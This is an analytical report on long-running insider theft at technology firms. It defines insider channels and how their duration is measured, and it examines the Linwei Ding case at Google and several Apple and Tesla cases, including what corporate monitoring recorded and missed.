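# Long-running insider channels in technology firms: what they are, how long they last and how they are found

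## What counts as an insider channel, and how its length is measured

An insider channel exists when someone who works for a firm repeatedly takes confidential material and repeatedly delivers it to an outside recipient, such as a competitor, a start-up, a criminal group or a government. In technology firms the material includes source code, chip designs and, at AI developers, model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Employees also steal by copying files once, often when leaving for another job. A channel does further damage because the recipient keeps getting new work as the firm produces it and can ask for whatever is still missing.

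Definitions of insider threats vary so much that totals based on them are not comparable, which makes it hard to establish how common channels are or how long they last. INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats*, a paper from a US association of intelligence and security organisations, says that no uniform set of terms exists and that organisations typically invent their own. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, divides insider threats by intent and includes both careless employees and thieves. In Britain, the official meaning of "insider" has changed. NPSA, the government's authority on protective security, used to reserve the word for people who exploited their legitimate access or intended to. The newer definition, in NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* (2024), covers anyone with authorised access, whatever they intend, and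 so includes all of a firm's staff.

### Who the insider is, and how it started

The broad sense is the more useful one. An insider is a person with authorised access to a firm's systems or premises, such as an employee or contractor, and the word carries no accusation. What needs sorting is how a person with access came to misuse it. CPNI (2021), as NPSA was then called, warned employers during the pandemic about people who try to join a workforce in order to do harm, existing staff whom a third party coerces or recruits, and existing staff who act on their own initiative. Those origins correspond to three types:

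- A **recruited insider** is an employee whom an outsider persuades, pays or pressures to supply material while still employed.
- A **self-appointed insider** is an employee who starts taking material on their own initiative, with or without a buyer in mind.
- A **placed insider** is a person who takes the job in order to gain access for someone else.

The labels describe only how a channel begins. Suppose an engineer copies some designs unprompted, offers them to a competitor, and then spends two years filling that competitor's requests for pay. The engineer still counts as self-appointed, although by the second year the arrangement looks just like recruitment. Origin is also hard to establish, because it depends on private conversations and a person under investigation has a reason to claim that somebody else suggested the idea.

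Placed insiders seem to be the smallest group. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, cites a 2013 study in which deliberate infiltration made up 6% of insider incidents. That figure covers insider incidents in general, not thefts of technology specifically, and it does not show how the other 94% divide between insiders who were recruited and those who started alone.

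### Once, on the way out, or again and again

Cases also differ in when the copying happens. In a single theft, the insider takes material on one occasion, however many files they copy. In departure theft, the copying is concentrated in the days or weeks around a resignation. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* notes that many thefts of intellectual property happen when employees are about to move jobs. In repeated taking, the insider copies material on separate occasions over months or years while continuing to work as usual.

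Some cases fall between the two categories. An employee who copies files throughout five months of negotiations with a new employer fits neither "days or weeks" nor the description of a settled long-term source. The dates of copying, compared with the date of resignation, are more informative than either label. A reader cannot classify a case if the record gives only the total number of files copied.

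### The test for a channel

An insider channel requires a serving insider to take material repeatedly and to deliver it repeatedly to an outside recipient. The taking and the delivery each need their own evidence. Copying usually leaves traces in the employer's systems, while evidence of delivery tends to come from elsewhere, such as messages with attachments, the firm's documents on a competitor's computers, or the recipient's testimony.

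Tasking and regular payment also strengthen a finding, but neither is necessary. In tasking, the recipient tells the insider what to obtain next, which shows that the recipient has looked at earlier material and wants more. Regular payments provide dates for the recipient's side of the arrangement. A source who acts out of conviction or friendship may take no money, and one who knows the technology better than the recipient may need no instructions.

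Repeatedly copying files into one's own account does not count as an insider channel if there is no evidence of delivery. People hoard their employer's files as samples of their work, as insurance in a dispute, or as raw material for a company they hope to found. All of these may break a contract and some are crimes, but they have not yet given an outsider a continuing source. The distinction matters for Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. His lawyer argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. An insider's own start-up can be a recipient, but only once other people there receive the material.

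This demanding test will miss some real channels, because delivery can take place on a private phone, in another country or in conversation, where the employer can't see it. "No delivery shown" therefore means that the evidence doesn't show a delivery, though one may have happened. Dropping the test, however, would mean counting every hoarder as somebody's agent, which would distort an estimate of how often outsiders run continuing sources more than the missed channels do.

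### Two clocks

A channel's length can be measured in at least two good ways. The collection span runs from the first known taking to the last. The detection lag runs from the first known taking to the employer's discovery of the channel. An invented case shows how the two can differ.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2018 | An engineer joins a chip firm |
| 1 March 2021 | First known copying of design files |
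| 1 June 2021 | First known delivery to a competitor |
| 1 December 2022 | Last known delivery |
| 1 March 2023 | Last known copying; the engineer moves to a team with no access to the designs |
| 1 March 2024 | An internal audit turns up the copying |
| 1 September 2024 | Prosecutors charge thefts between 1 January and 31 December 2022 |

The collection span is two years, from March 2021 to March 2023. The detection lag is three years, from March 2021 to March 2024, because the firm did not find out until a year after the engineer stopped collecting.

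The same table supports other durations. Deliveries went on for eighteen months. The charges cover one year, perhaps because prosecutors chose the documents they could most easily prove to be secret. A journalist who counts from hiring to discovery will write that the firm employed a thief for six years. Each figure is valid, but averaging the eighteen months from one case with the six years from another gives a meaningless number, because the two measure different things.

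Published spans are better read as minimums, because they cover only known activity. If examiners later find an old backup with copies from March 2020, the span grows to three years and the lag to four. Investigators can only look back as far as the records go. At a firm that keeps its access logs for eighteen months, a theft that began five years ago may appear to have begun eighteen months ago, unless the stolen files turn up with older dates.

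The lag can be the shorter of the two, because an employer that discovers a channel may let the taking continue for a while so that the police can identify the recipient. As defined here, the lag runs until the firm knows about the channel, even if an intelligence agency learned of the source long before telling the firm.

Many firms try to shorten that lag with data loss prevention software, which logs or blocks transfers of company files to places outside the company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had such a system, which monitored and logged "certain data transfers" to and from its network. The word "certain" matters because such software follows rules about which files and destinations count, and a transfer that matches no rule raises no alarm. A logged transfer is discovered only when someone reads the entry. If the software records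 an upload on the first day and nobody reads the entry for two years, the detection lag is two years. Investigators can still often use the entry to date the first taking.

### The two US crimes

Much of the public record comes from American courts, where two federal crimes come up repeatedly. Both involve trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it.

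Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. § 1832) is taking a trade secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that the theft will harm the owner. The thief can be the person who benefits, no foreign state has to be involved, and nobody has to actually benefit. The maximum prison term is ten years.

Economic espionage is taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls (a "foreign instrumentality") or its agent. The benefit may be strategic or reputational as well as economic. The US Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* sets the maximum penalty for an individual at fifteen years in prison and a $5 million fine. A private company is not a foreign instrumentality merely because it is foreign. *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal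 appeals court for the western states, limits the term to organisations that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates.

Neither crime requires a channel. The companion instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, lists copying and uploading beside delivering and sending, and any one of these is enough. A federal judge took the same view of economic espionage in 2025, holding that prosecutors need not show that the secret was disclosed or that a foreign government sponsored the theft, as reported in Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech* (2025). Convictions for attempt or conspiracy are even weaker evidence that documents moved, because the government need not show that the information was in fact a trade secret.

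The number of convictions under these two sections is therefore a poor measure of the number of channels. It includes cases without a channel, since one night's copying is enough for guilt. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors also sometimes charge the same conduct as computer fraud, wire fraud or acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so some channels are left out.

### Charged, proved, set aside

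Court documents differ greatly in what they establish, and the most detailed ones often establish the least. An indictment is the formal accusation that a grand jury approves after hearing the prosecutors' side, and it may contain dozens of paragraphs of dates, messages and file counts. But the Ninth Circuit's *1.2 The Charge* (2019), an instruction that judges in the western states can read to jurors, says the indictment "is not evidence and does not prove anything". An indictment is still frequently the best source available for a chronology, so long as the reader remembers that it contains allegations.

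A guilty verdict is much stronger evidence, because it means the jury found every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. It does not mean the jury accepted every paragraph of the indictment. Delivery is not an element of either crime, so a conviction can leave open whether anyone outside received anything. A guilty plea can be more informative here, because the defendant usually admits to a written set of facts, although lawyers on both sides have negotiated the wording.

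A judge may still acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict. Under Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the defence has fourteen days from the verdict to ask for this. The judge considers whether any rational jury could have convicted on the evidence, read in the way most favourable to the prosecution, and does not weigh the witnesses again. An acquittal is a serious finding that the proof had a gap, and it overrides the verdict on the counts it covers. It leaves the other counts standing and does not establish that the defendant did nothing.

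A jury's verdict is not always final either. In *US v. Bijan Rafiekian*, Wynn (2023), writing for another federal appeals court, recounted that a jury convicted Rafiekian in 2019 of conspiracy and of acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The trial judge then acquitted him on both charges, and the appeals court reversed the acquittals. The case was back before that court four years after the verdict. The sensible practice is to use the latest ruling on each count and note any pending appeal.

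### Which evidence answers which question

Court cases are most useful for showing how a particular theft unfolded, including who approached whom, what was taken and on which dates. They are poor evidence of how often such thefts happen, because they cover only the ones that were detected.

Coded case files, in which researchers record the same facts about many offenders, can show which patterns are common among discovered cases, and employer surveys add incidents that never reached a court. But the case files still leave out anyone who was never caught. For example, a US defence research centre's study of people who removed military resources without permission, published in Small Wars Journal (2025), included only offenders arrested after 19 November 1985. A source who worked for twenty years and retired undetected could not be in such a sample. Statisticians call this right truncation,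 and it makes the typical channel look shorter than it is.

A spy service's archives partly avoid that problem because its officers recorded their sources whether or not the other side found them. They are the best evidence of how long a source inside a firm can last when a professional organisation runs it, although the surviving archives cover older technology and a state with unusual resources. Tests of monitoring software give evidence of how likely an employer is to notice a channel that is still running. Assessments of AI developers help show what a long-serving insider there could supply, which depends on who has access to the model weights, code and research plans.

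## The Google engineer who copied AI chip and data centre documents

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded company documents about the chips, machines and software that Google uses to train large AI models to a personal account, on and off for almost a year. Google found out 587 days after the first upload. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of trade secret theft and economic espionage, and in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Because prosecutors published two detailed indictments and then defended their account at trial, readers can follow the copying almost day by day and see which of the prosecutors' claims held up in court.

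### From the first upload to the discovery

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, he began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020, and the recruiter later introduced him to six companies, with little result. In April 2022 the recruiter passed on an invitation from Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. Ding and Yuan spoke in May, apparently on the 5th.

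Ding began copying the files during a job search. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and the superseding indictment a year later both date his first upload to 21 May 2022 and the end of the main series to 2 May 2023. Both also date Rongshu's emails about making him its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month, from 13 June 2022, after the copying had started. Trial evidence showed that he had already spoken to Rongshu's chairman when he uploaded the first files.

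Ding copied the files in batches, with 129 on the first day and nearly 600 documents by the end of July, according to The Wire China. He accepted Rongshu's offer, flew to China on 29 October and stayed until 25 March 2023 while still employed by Google. In December he started joining meetings with investors. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded a second batch of alleged secrets in 2023, around the time he and Yuan founded an AI supercomputing company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

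Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023, and by 30 May he was running the new venture, Zhisuan. That day he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator. Prosecutors said he supplied a reference from a Google vice president he had never met, using an email account he had created in the man's name. MiraclePlus admitted him in August, and on 24 November he pitched Zhisuan at its investor day in Beijing.

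On 2 December, while still in China, he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's information in his possession, and the investigator closed the case. The earlier files were still in the first account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, Ding downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The download therefore came after he signed the statement.

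He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at the investor day as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google's investigators then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Main series of uploads | 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | 346 |
| Collection span, if the December upload counts | 21 May 2022 to 2 December 2023 | 560 |
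| End of the main series to discovery | 2 May 2023 to 29 December 2023 | 241 |
| Detection lag | 21 May 2022 to 29 December 2023 | 587 |
| December upload to the interview about it | 2 to 8 December 2023 | 6 |

The 346-day figure is a better measure of the activity than the 560-day one, which includes seven months without a known upload of confidential documents. The lag could also be measured to 8 December, making it 566 days, since by then Google knew that Ding had put company files in a personal account, although it knew only about the 66 new files.

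All these figures count from the first upload, but the copying probably began earlier. Ding first saved material in notes on his work laptop, and he uploaded 129 files in one day, which suggests he had collected them over time. Bloomberg Government reported that prosecutors, in closing arguments, described eighteen months of copying and uploading that ended in April 2023. That would put the start in late 2021. The longer period may include the note-taking, when the material was still on Google's equipment.

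### What Google's safeguards recorded and missed

Google's logs recorded the uploads in the main series, but no alarm went off. Matt Linton, a member of the security team, explained at the trial that the data loss prevention software looked for identifying details, such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from, and that Ding's way of copying removed them.

Nobody was likely to find the entries by chance. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, The Wire China reported from the testimony, or roughly two billion over the 346 days of the main series. If each of Ding's 1,255 documents produced one entry, his were about one in 1.65 million. A search under Ding's name could find them quickly, as Google showed on 29 December, but until then nobody had a reason to search that far back.

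Google also compared where employees scanned their badges with where their accounts connected to the network. A mismatch was supposed to send an "Impossible Location Signal" to the security team, according to the US Department of Justice. On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 an intern scanned Ding's badge in California while he was in China, and Google failed to act on the mismatch. The entrance cameras had filmed her, but investigators watched the footage only after the tip. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up. She also said that staff often scanned badges for one another after Google tightened its office attendance rules that year. If so, badge records would have been unreliable even without any theft.

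Another rule automatically limited network access for staff who travelled to China, but it did not prevent Ding's upload from there on 2 December. The indictments did not explain what Google knew about his five months in China the previous winter.

Access controls may have helped even less. Prosecutors wrote that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. But Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). If that many people can open a document, an engineer who reads it does nothing unusual, so the firm has to catch the theft when the engineer copies or uploads it.

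The inquiry of 8 December is harder to excuse. Some of the 66 files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that Ding was about to leave and poach colleagues. Its investigator, Bradley Fuller, asked Ding whether he had another job or was looking for one. Ding said no, and said he had kept the files as evidence of his own work. Fuller noticed that Ding seemed to be away from the office, in a very dark room. Ding was in Beijing, where it was one in the morning.

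Fuller was checking whether Ding was taking files because he planned to leave, and Ding's answers suggested only a minor breach of the rules. Google then relied on his signed statement instead of checking it. The statement covered all of his devices and accounts, and a search of his past uploads would have shown whether he had more than 66 files to delete. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems too harsh for the missed uploads, which the software had no rule to catch, but fair for the inquiry, because the investigators knew Ding's name and account and did not search his earlier uploads.

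Google reopened the matter after receiving information from outside the company about the investor day. It is not publicly known who provided it. The tip contradicted what Ding had told Fuller and gave the security team a reason to read logs it already had. The three weeks between the interview and the tip nearly gave Ding time to leave the country. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January, and agents searched his home the next day.

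### How much he took

Published accounts of the theft give figures from 105 documents to 14,000 files, mostly because they count different units. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that only a small part of this was secret in the legal sense.

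| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the first account, as alleged in March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the same account, as alleged in February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything in the main series, as the government put it after the trial |
| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
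| 66 files | The separate upload of December 2023 |

The "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's press release are therefore the alleged secrets, and the "14,000 files" in Bloomberg Government's report of the opening statements must be pages. The alleged secrets made up about 8% of the documents and 17% of the pages. The other documents still mattered for detection because each upload was another chance to notice him.

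The number of charges also grew, from four counts of trade secret theft in the first indictment to fourteen counts in the second. The second indictment sorted the material into seven categories, covering Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds around chips from another supplier, and its networking hardware. It charged each category once as trade secret theft and once as economic espionage.

### The trial

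Prosecutors argued that Ding's uploads kept pace with his business plans. One of them, Molly Priedeman, told the jury that he uploaded more Google documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail. Some of the dates support this. In April 2023 he and Yuan met several large investment firms, and one of them, Sinovation Ventures, replied that many technical points were missing. Most of the alleged secrets fit the claim less well, because 55 of the 105 documents were in the account by the end of July 2022, by The Wire China's count, months before the investor meetings began. Ding's search for a new job explains those uploads better.

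The defence said that Ding habitually took notes to remember his work, and that being a bad employee is not a crime. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, which was the defence's best factual point. But the theft charge does not require proof that he passed them on.

Ding's lawyers therefore also disputed that the documents contained trade secrets, arguing that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. Besides the wide access, they pointed to documents without any confidentiality notice, a cartoon marked "Confidential" and technology that Google had already disclosed in patents. Their expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that someone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. The government's experts said the documents would let a competitor skip large parts of a design process that had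 taken Google more than ten years.

These opinions are compatible because a document can save a competitor years of work without containing enough to build the machine, and the legal test is only whether secrecy gives the document value. The jury deliberated for about three hours on 28 and 29 January 2026 and found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts.

### One crime or two

The espionage counts depended on whether Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, or knew that he would, when he took the secrets. In June 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, refused to dismiss these counts but said the claim that Ding intended to help China, rather than himself, "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024).

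The timing was a problem because Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies took place between September and December 2023, after the main uploads had ended in May. In early November he reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was ready to invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan. He also met officials from a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing, and his investor-day slides named a state-owned supercomputer maker as a prospective customer. Around early December he applied to a talent programme overseen by a Shanghai district.

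Prosecutors tried to close the gap by arguing that part of the crime took place in December. They said Ding stole the secrets again that month when he downloaded them from the cloud to his own computer, by which time he was plainly courting state bodies. At a hearing in May 2026, Roland Chang called the uploads and the download "two separate instances of the same crime". In June, Priedeman instead described a continuing course of conduct, with the same secrets and the same goal, which would also include the December download.

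Chhabria accepted neither. He reasoned that each upload could be a separate theft because Ding took different information each time, whereas the download only moved what Ding had already stolen to another medium. At a hearing covered by Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he also told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. The indictment supports him, since the dates in all fourteen counts stop at 17 April 2023. By the same reasoning, the download does not lengthen the collection span, because it took no new material from Google.

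The prosecutors also argued that Ding already had the intent when he made the uploads. Casey Boome said a reasonable jury could find that he had formed the plan as early as May 2022 to work with Chinese state bodies. Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's purpose in the spring from meetings in November.

On 29 June 2026 the judge upheld Ding's theft convictions and refused a new trial. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023 Ding had at most formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese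 government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The order also used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* applied to the theft. Two practising lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that the ruling shows how bad timing and a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

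The government can reasonably reply to part of this that someone who plans to sell a state body a computing system based on stolen designs presumably knows the buyer will benefit, and the statute covers knowledge as well as intent. But this holds only if Ding already had such customers in mind while he was uploading the files, and the evidence for that is thin.

### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

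On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under a 2022 law against intellectual property theft. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them as three investment partnerships, Zhisuan and the management company of MiraclePlus. Rongshu is not among them. The sanctions block the partnerships' property and prohibit all transactions with them except imports of goods, according to *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the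 Treasury's sanctions office.

ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes a State Department statement that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023. Officials made this decision without having to prove the claim to a jury. The wording is broad enough to cover a company whose founder took the files, whether or not he showed them to anyone else there. The date excludes the 2022 uploads, which contained more than half of the alleged secrets. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that none of the country's progress in AI came from stolen secrets.

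The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. An appeals court could restore the jury's verdict on the espionage counts, as another appeals court did in the Rafiekian case.

### Whether this was an insider channel

On present evidence, Ding was not running an insider channel, because a channel needs repeated delivery as well as repeated taking, and nobody has shown that any of the 105 documents reached another person. He did take material repeatedly over many months. The jury found this, the judge upheld the finding, and his own lawyers agreed that he had copied the notes.

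In August 2022, while Ding still worked at Google, an outsider named Yuan sent him a screenshot that mentioned the company's internal website and asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about it the following Thursday. Ding replied that it would be better to talk once he was back, and that the documents were confidential but knowledge was not after one left the job. It is not known whether he later gave the talk.

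On 19 August 2023, Ding uploaded a product demonstration for MiraclePlus from his work laptop and shared it with anyone who had the link. An executive at the incubator watched it three days later. Prosecutors said the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. If they were right, the video may count as one delivery, though of a presentation rather than the copied documents.

The investors' questions do not amount to tasking either, because asking a founder how his product will work is not the same as asking him to take his employer's files. Sinovation's complaint about missing detail suggests that Ding had shown it little of what he had taken.

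Recruiters and a start-up wanted to hire Ding, but there is no evidence that any of them asked him to copy documents, so he belongs with the self-appointed insiders. There is even less evidence that a state recruited him. He approached the Shanghai talent programme himself, seven months after the main uploads had ended, and the state bodies he met in the autumn of 2023 were possible investors and customers for his company.

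## The Apple and Tesla cases: copying around a change of job

Google took 587 days to find Ding's uploads. Apple needed only a few days to find what its engineer Xiaolang Zhang had copied, because Zhang resigned and Apple checked its logs immediately. US prosecutors have charged Zhang and two other engineers from Apple's self-driving car project with trade secret theft, and Tesla has sued two of its own engineers over copied software. Nobody has shown that any of the five delivered material to an outsider, so none is known to have run an insider channel. In a sixth case, from 2020, an outsider offered a Tesla employee money for help, and the employee reported the offer.

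Zhang and the outsider in the 2020 case pleaded guilty. The entries for the other four are allegations by prosecutors in the Apple cases and by Tesla in its civil suits.

| Case | Collection span | Detection lag | Trigger of discovery | Evidence of delivery | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Files: 2 days, 28 to 30 April 2018. With hardware: over 4 weeks | Files: 3 to 4 days. Hardware: over a month | Resignation | None | Guilty plea in 2022; 120 days in prison |
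| Weibao Wang, Apple | 4 days, 14 to 18 April 2018, or 20 months if a puzzling date is right | 2 to 7 weeks, or about 21 months | Log review in the month after he left | None | Charged in 2023; in China, untried |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple | About 7 months, June 2018 to January 2019 | About 7 months | A colleague saw him taking photographs | None | Charged in 2019; pleaded not guilty; no outcome reported |
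| Guangzhi Cao, Tesla | Some weeks in late 2018 | Under 6 months | Apparently checks after he left | None | Civil suit, settled in 2021 |
| Alex Khatilov, Tesla | At most 9 days, from 28 December 2020 | At most 9 days | Security staff noticed the transfers | None | Civil suit; judge ordered the files returned |
| Recruitment attempt, Tesla, 2020 | No taking | Does not apply | The employee reported the offer | None | Recruiter pleaded guilty; time served |

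### Zhang: three days of downloads

Zhang designed and tested circuit boards for Apple's secret car project. The fullest account is an FBI agent's affidavit in Proudfoot's *Criminal Complaint* (2018). Zhang went on paternity leave on 1 April 2018 and travelled to China with his family. On 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his mother, who was in poor health. He added that he was going to work for Xpeng, a Chinese electric car start-up. The supervisor found him evasive and called in a colleague from security. Zhang handed over two phones and a laptop, and Apple immediately shut off his network access and his badge.

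The next day Apple's staff began comparing his recent activity with his past activity. In one database they found 3,390 log entries for 28 and 29 April, more than twice the 1,484 he had generated in the nine months to the end of March. In another he had generated 581 entries on 28 April alone, compared with 610 in the whole previous month. Each entry records an action in the database, so these are not counts of files. Badge records and camera footage showed that he was on campus that Saturday night, while he was still on leave. He left the building with a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

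Apple interviewed Zhang on 2 May. He first denied the Saturday visit, then admitted it and said he had moved project data to his wife's laptop. He left to get the laptop and returned within an hour. It held a folder of about 40 gigabytes, and Apple's examiners judged roughly 60% of the data on the machine "highly problematic". The figure of 24 gigabytes in press reports such as *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) is probably 60% of those 40 gigabytes.

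Zhang also admitted taking two circuit boards and a server from a lab before his leave began, which complicates the picture of a last-minute theft. Apple therefore had at least a month to notice that the server was missing, but Proudfoot's account gives no sign that anyone did. Zhang said he had thought the equipment would help him in another job at Apple. This explanation is not absurd, because he had been negotiating a transfer to a different research programme there.

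Other material may be older still. At sentencing, the judge ordered Zhang to forfeit papers from the car project and confidential documents belonging to two chip companies, Marvell and TSMC, according to the U.S. District Court, Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024). The minutes don't record how or when he got the chip companies' documents, and the charge covered only one Apple file, a 25-page set of circuit board drawings. He could have built up such a collection by habitually keeping work papers or by gathering them for a purpose.

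Zhang had very little time to deliver the files. The laptop's records show transfers on 29 and 30 April, and Apple had the machine by 2 May. He told Apple that he had not sent the data on. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Xpeng denied any connection with the case.

FBI agents arrested Zhang at San Jose airport on 7 July 2018, after he bought a last-minute ticket to China. He pleaded guilty in August 2022. In February 2024 he received 120 days in prison and three years of supervised release, and he agreed to pay $146,984 in restitution. The judge granted the government's request for a lower sentence under a guideline for defendants who help the authorities investigate other people. Hearing reported that the plea agreement was under seal. The government may therefore know more than the public about who, if anyone, was waiting for the files.

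### Wang: the August 2016 date

Weibao Wang, a software engineer, left the same project two weeks before Zhang did. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of April 2023 gives these dates:

- 7 March 2016: Wang joins Apple.
- 22 November 2017: he accepts a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars.
- 3 April 2018: he tells his supervisor that he is resigning, without naming the new employer.
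- 16 April 2018: his last day.
- May 2018: Apple reviews its access logs and finds that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in the days before he left.

Five of the six counts fit the pattern of an employee taking files shortly before leaving. Prosecutors date three of them to 14 and 15 April, one to 18 April and one to April generally. But they date the first count, which covers the project's entire source code, to "on or about August 11, 2016". That was five months after Wang started and fifteen months before he signed with the other company. If he took the code then, a coming change of job does not explain it, and he collected material over 615 days rather than four.

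The 2016 date that some journalists gave appears in the indictment and again in *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The release is weak confirmation because it copies the indictment's list of counts. It also contains a mistake of its own, putting Wang's new contract more than two and a half years after he gained access to Apple's secrets, although he had then been at the company for only twenty months.

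The indictment itself makes the August 2016 date hard to interpret. Agents who searched Wang's home found the whole source code "as it existed at the time surrounding WANG's departure from Apple", but a copy made in August 2016 could not contain code that his colleagues wrote in 2017. Either Wang copied the code at least twice, or he copied it once in 2016 and kept the copy up to date, or August 2016 is not when a theft took place.

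Only the second possibility would amount to long-running collection, and prosecutors did not allege it. They charged one date for the source code and described no series of copies. The third possibility seems the most likely. A file or folder can keep its original date when somebody moves it, so a working copy that Wang set up legitimately in 2016 could still have carried that date when he took it home in 2018. The count for 18 April supports this explanation. It is dated two days after his last day, which suggests that investigators took at least some dates from files on his own devices and not from Apple's logs. This is an inference, and there has been no trial that might have settled the point. On the present evidence, Wang's case is an alleged theft on departure, although one early date remains unexplained.

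Wang resigned from Apple 132 days after signing the new contract. During that time he had a reason to collect material for his next job and full access to the databases, and Apple did not know about the conflict of interest. However, none of the six counts falls in that period, and people also delay resigning for ordinary reasons, such as a bonus, a visa or an agreed start date. NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* described Wang as having stolen technology "while secretly working for a Chinese company". That goes further than the indictment, in which he had accepted a job but not yet begun it. Prosecutors did not allege that the new employer asked him for anything.

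They did allege that most of the files were last opened after he had left Apple, while he was working for the other company. This is better evidence of use than anything in Zhang's case, but it isn't evidence that he gave the files to anyone, since an engineer can consult old files alone at home.

It is unclear why Apple looked at the logs in May. *USA v. Wang*, a commentary by the US law firm Foley & Lardner, credits Apple's "periodic reviews" of access to sensitive databases, but the indictment does not give a reason. The timing suggests that Zhang's resignation may have led Apple to Wang. Apple began going through Zhang's use of the project's databases on 1 May, and might naturally have gone on to check others who had recently left the same project. If so, Wang's own departure had not been enough to expose him. Federal agents later searched both men's homes on the same day, 27 June 2018.

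During the search, Wang told the agents he had no plans to travel. At 8:34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Guangzhou, and he left before midnight. *AirDrop偷走機密 蘋果造車洩密案* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese review of the three cases, reports that he was still in China in November 2026.

### Chen: what a colleague saw

Jizhong Chen joined the car project as a hardware engineer in the summer of 2018, around the time Apple was dealing with Zhang and Wang. On 11 January 2019 a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure workspace, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese man Jizhong Chen ‘stole Apple’s future-car secrets for company in China’*. The colleague told Apple's security department.

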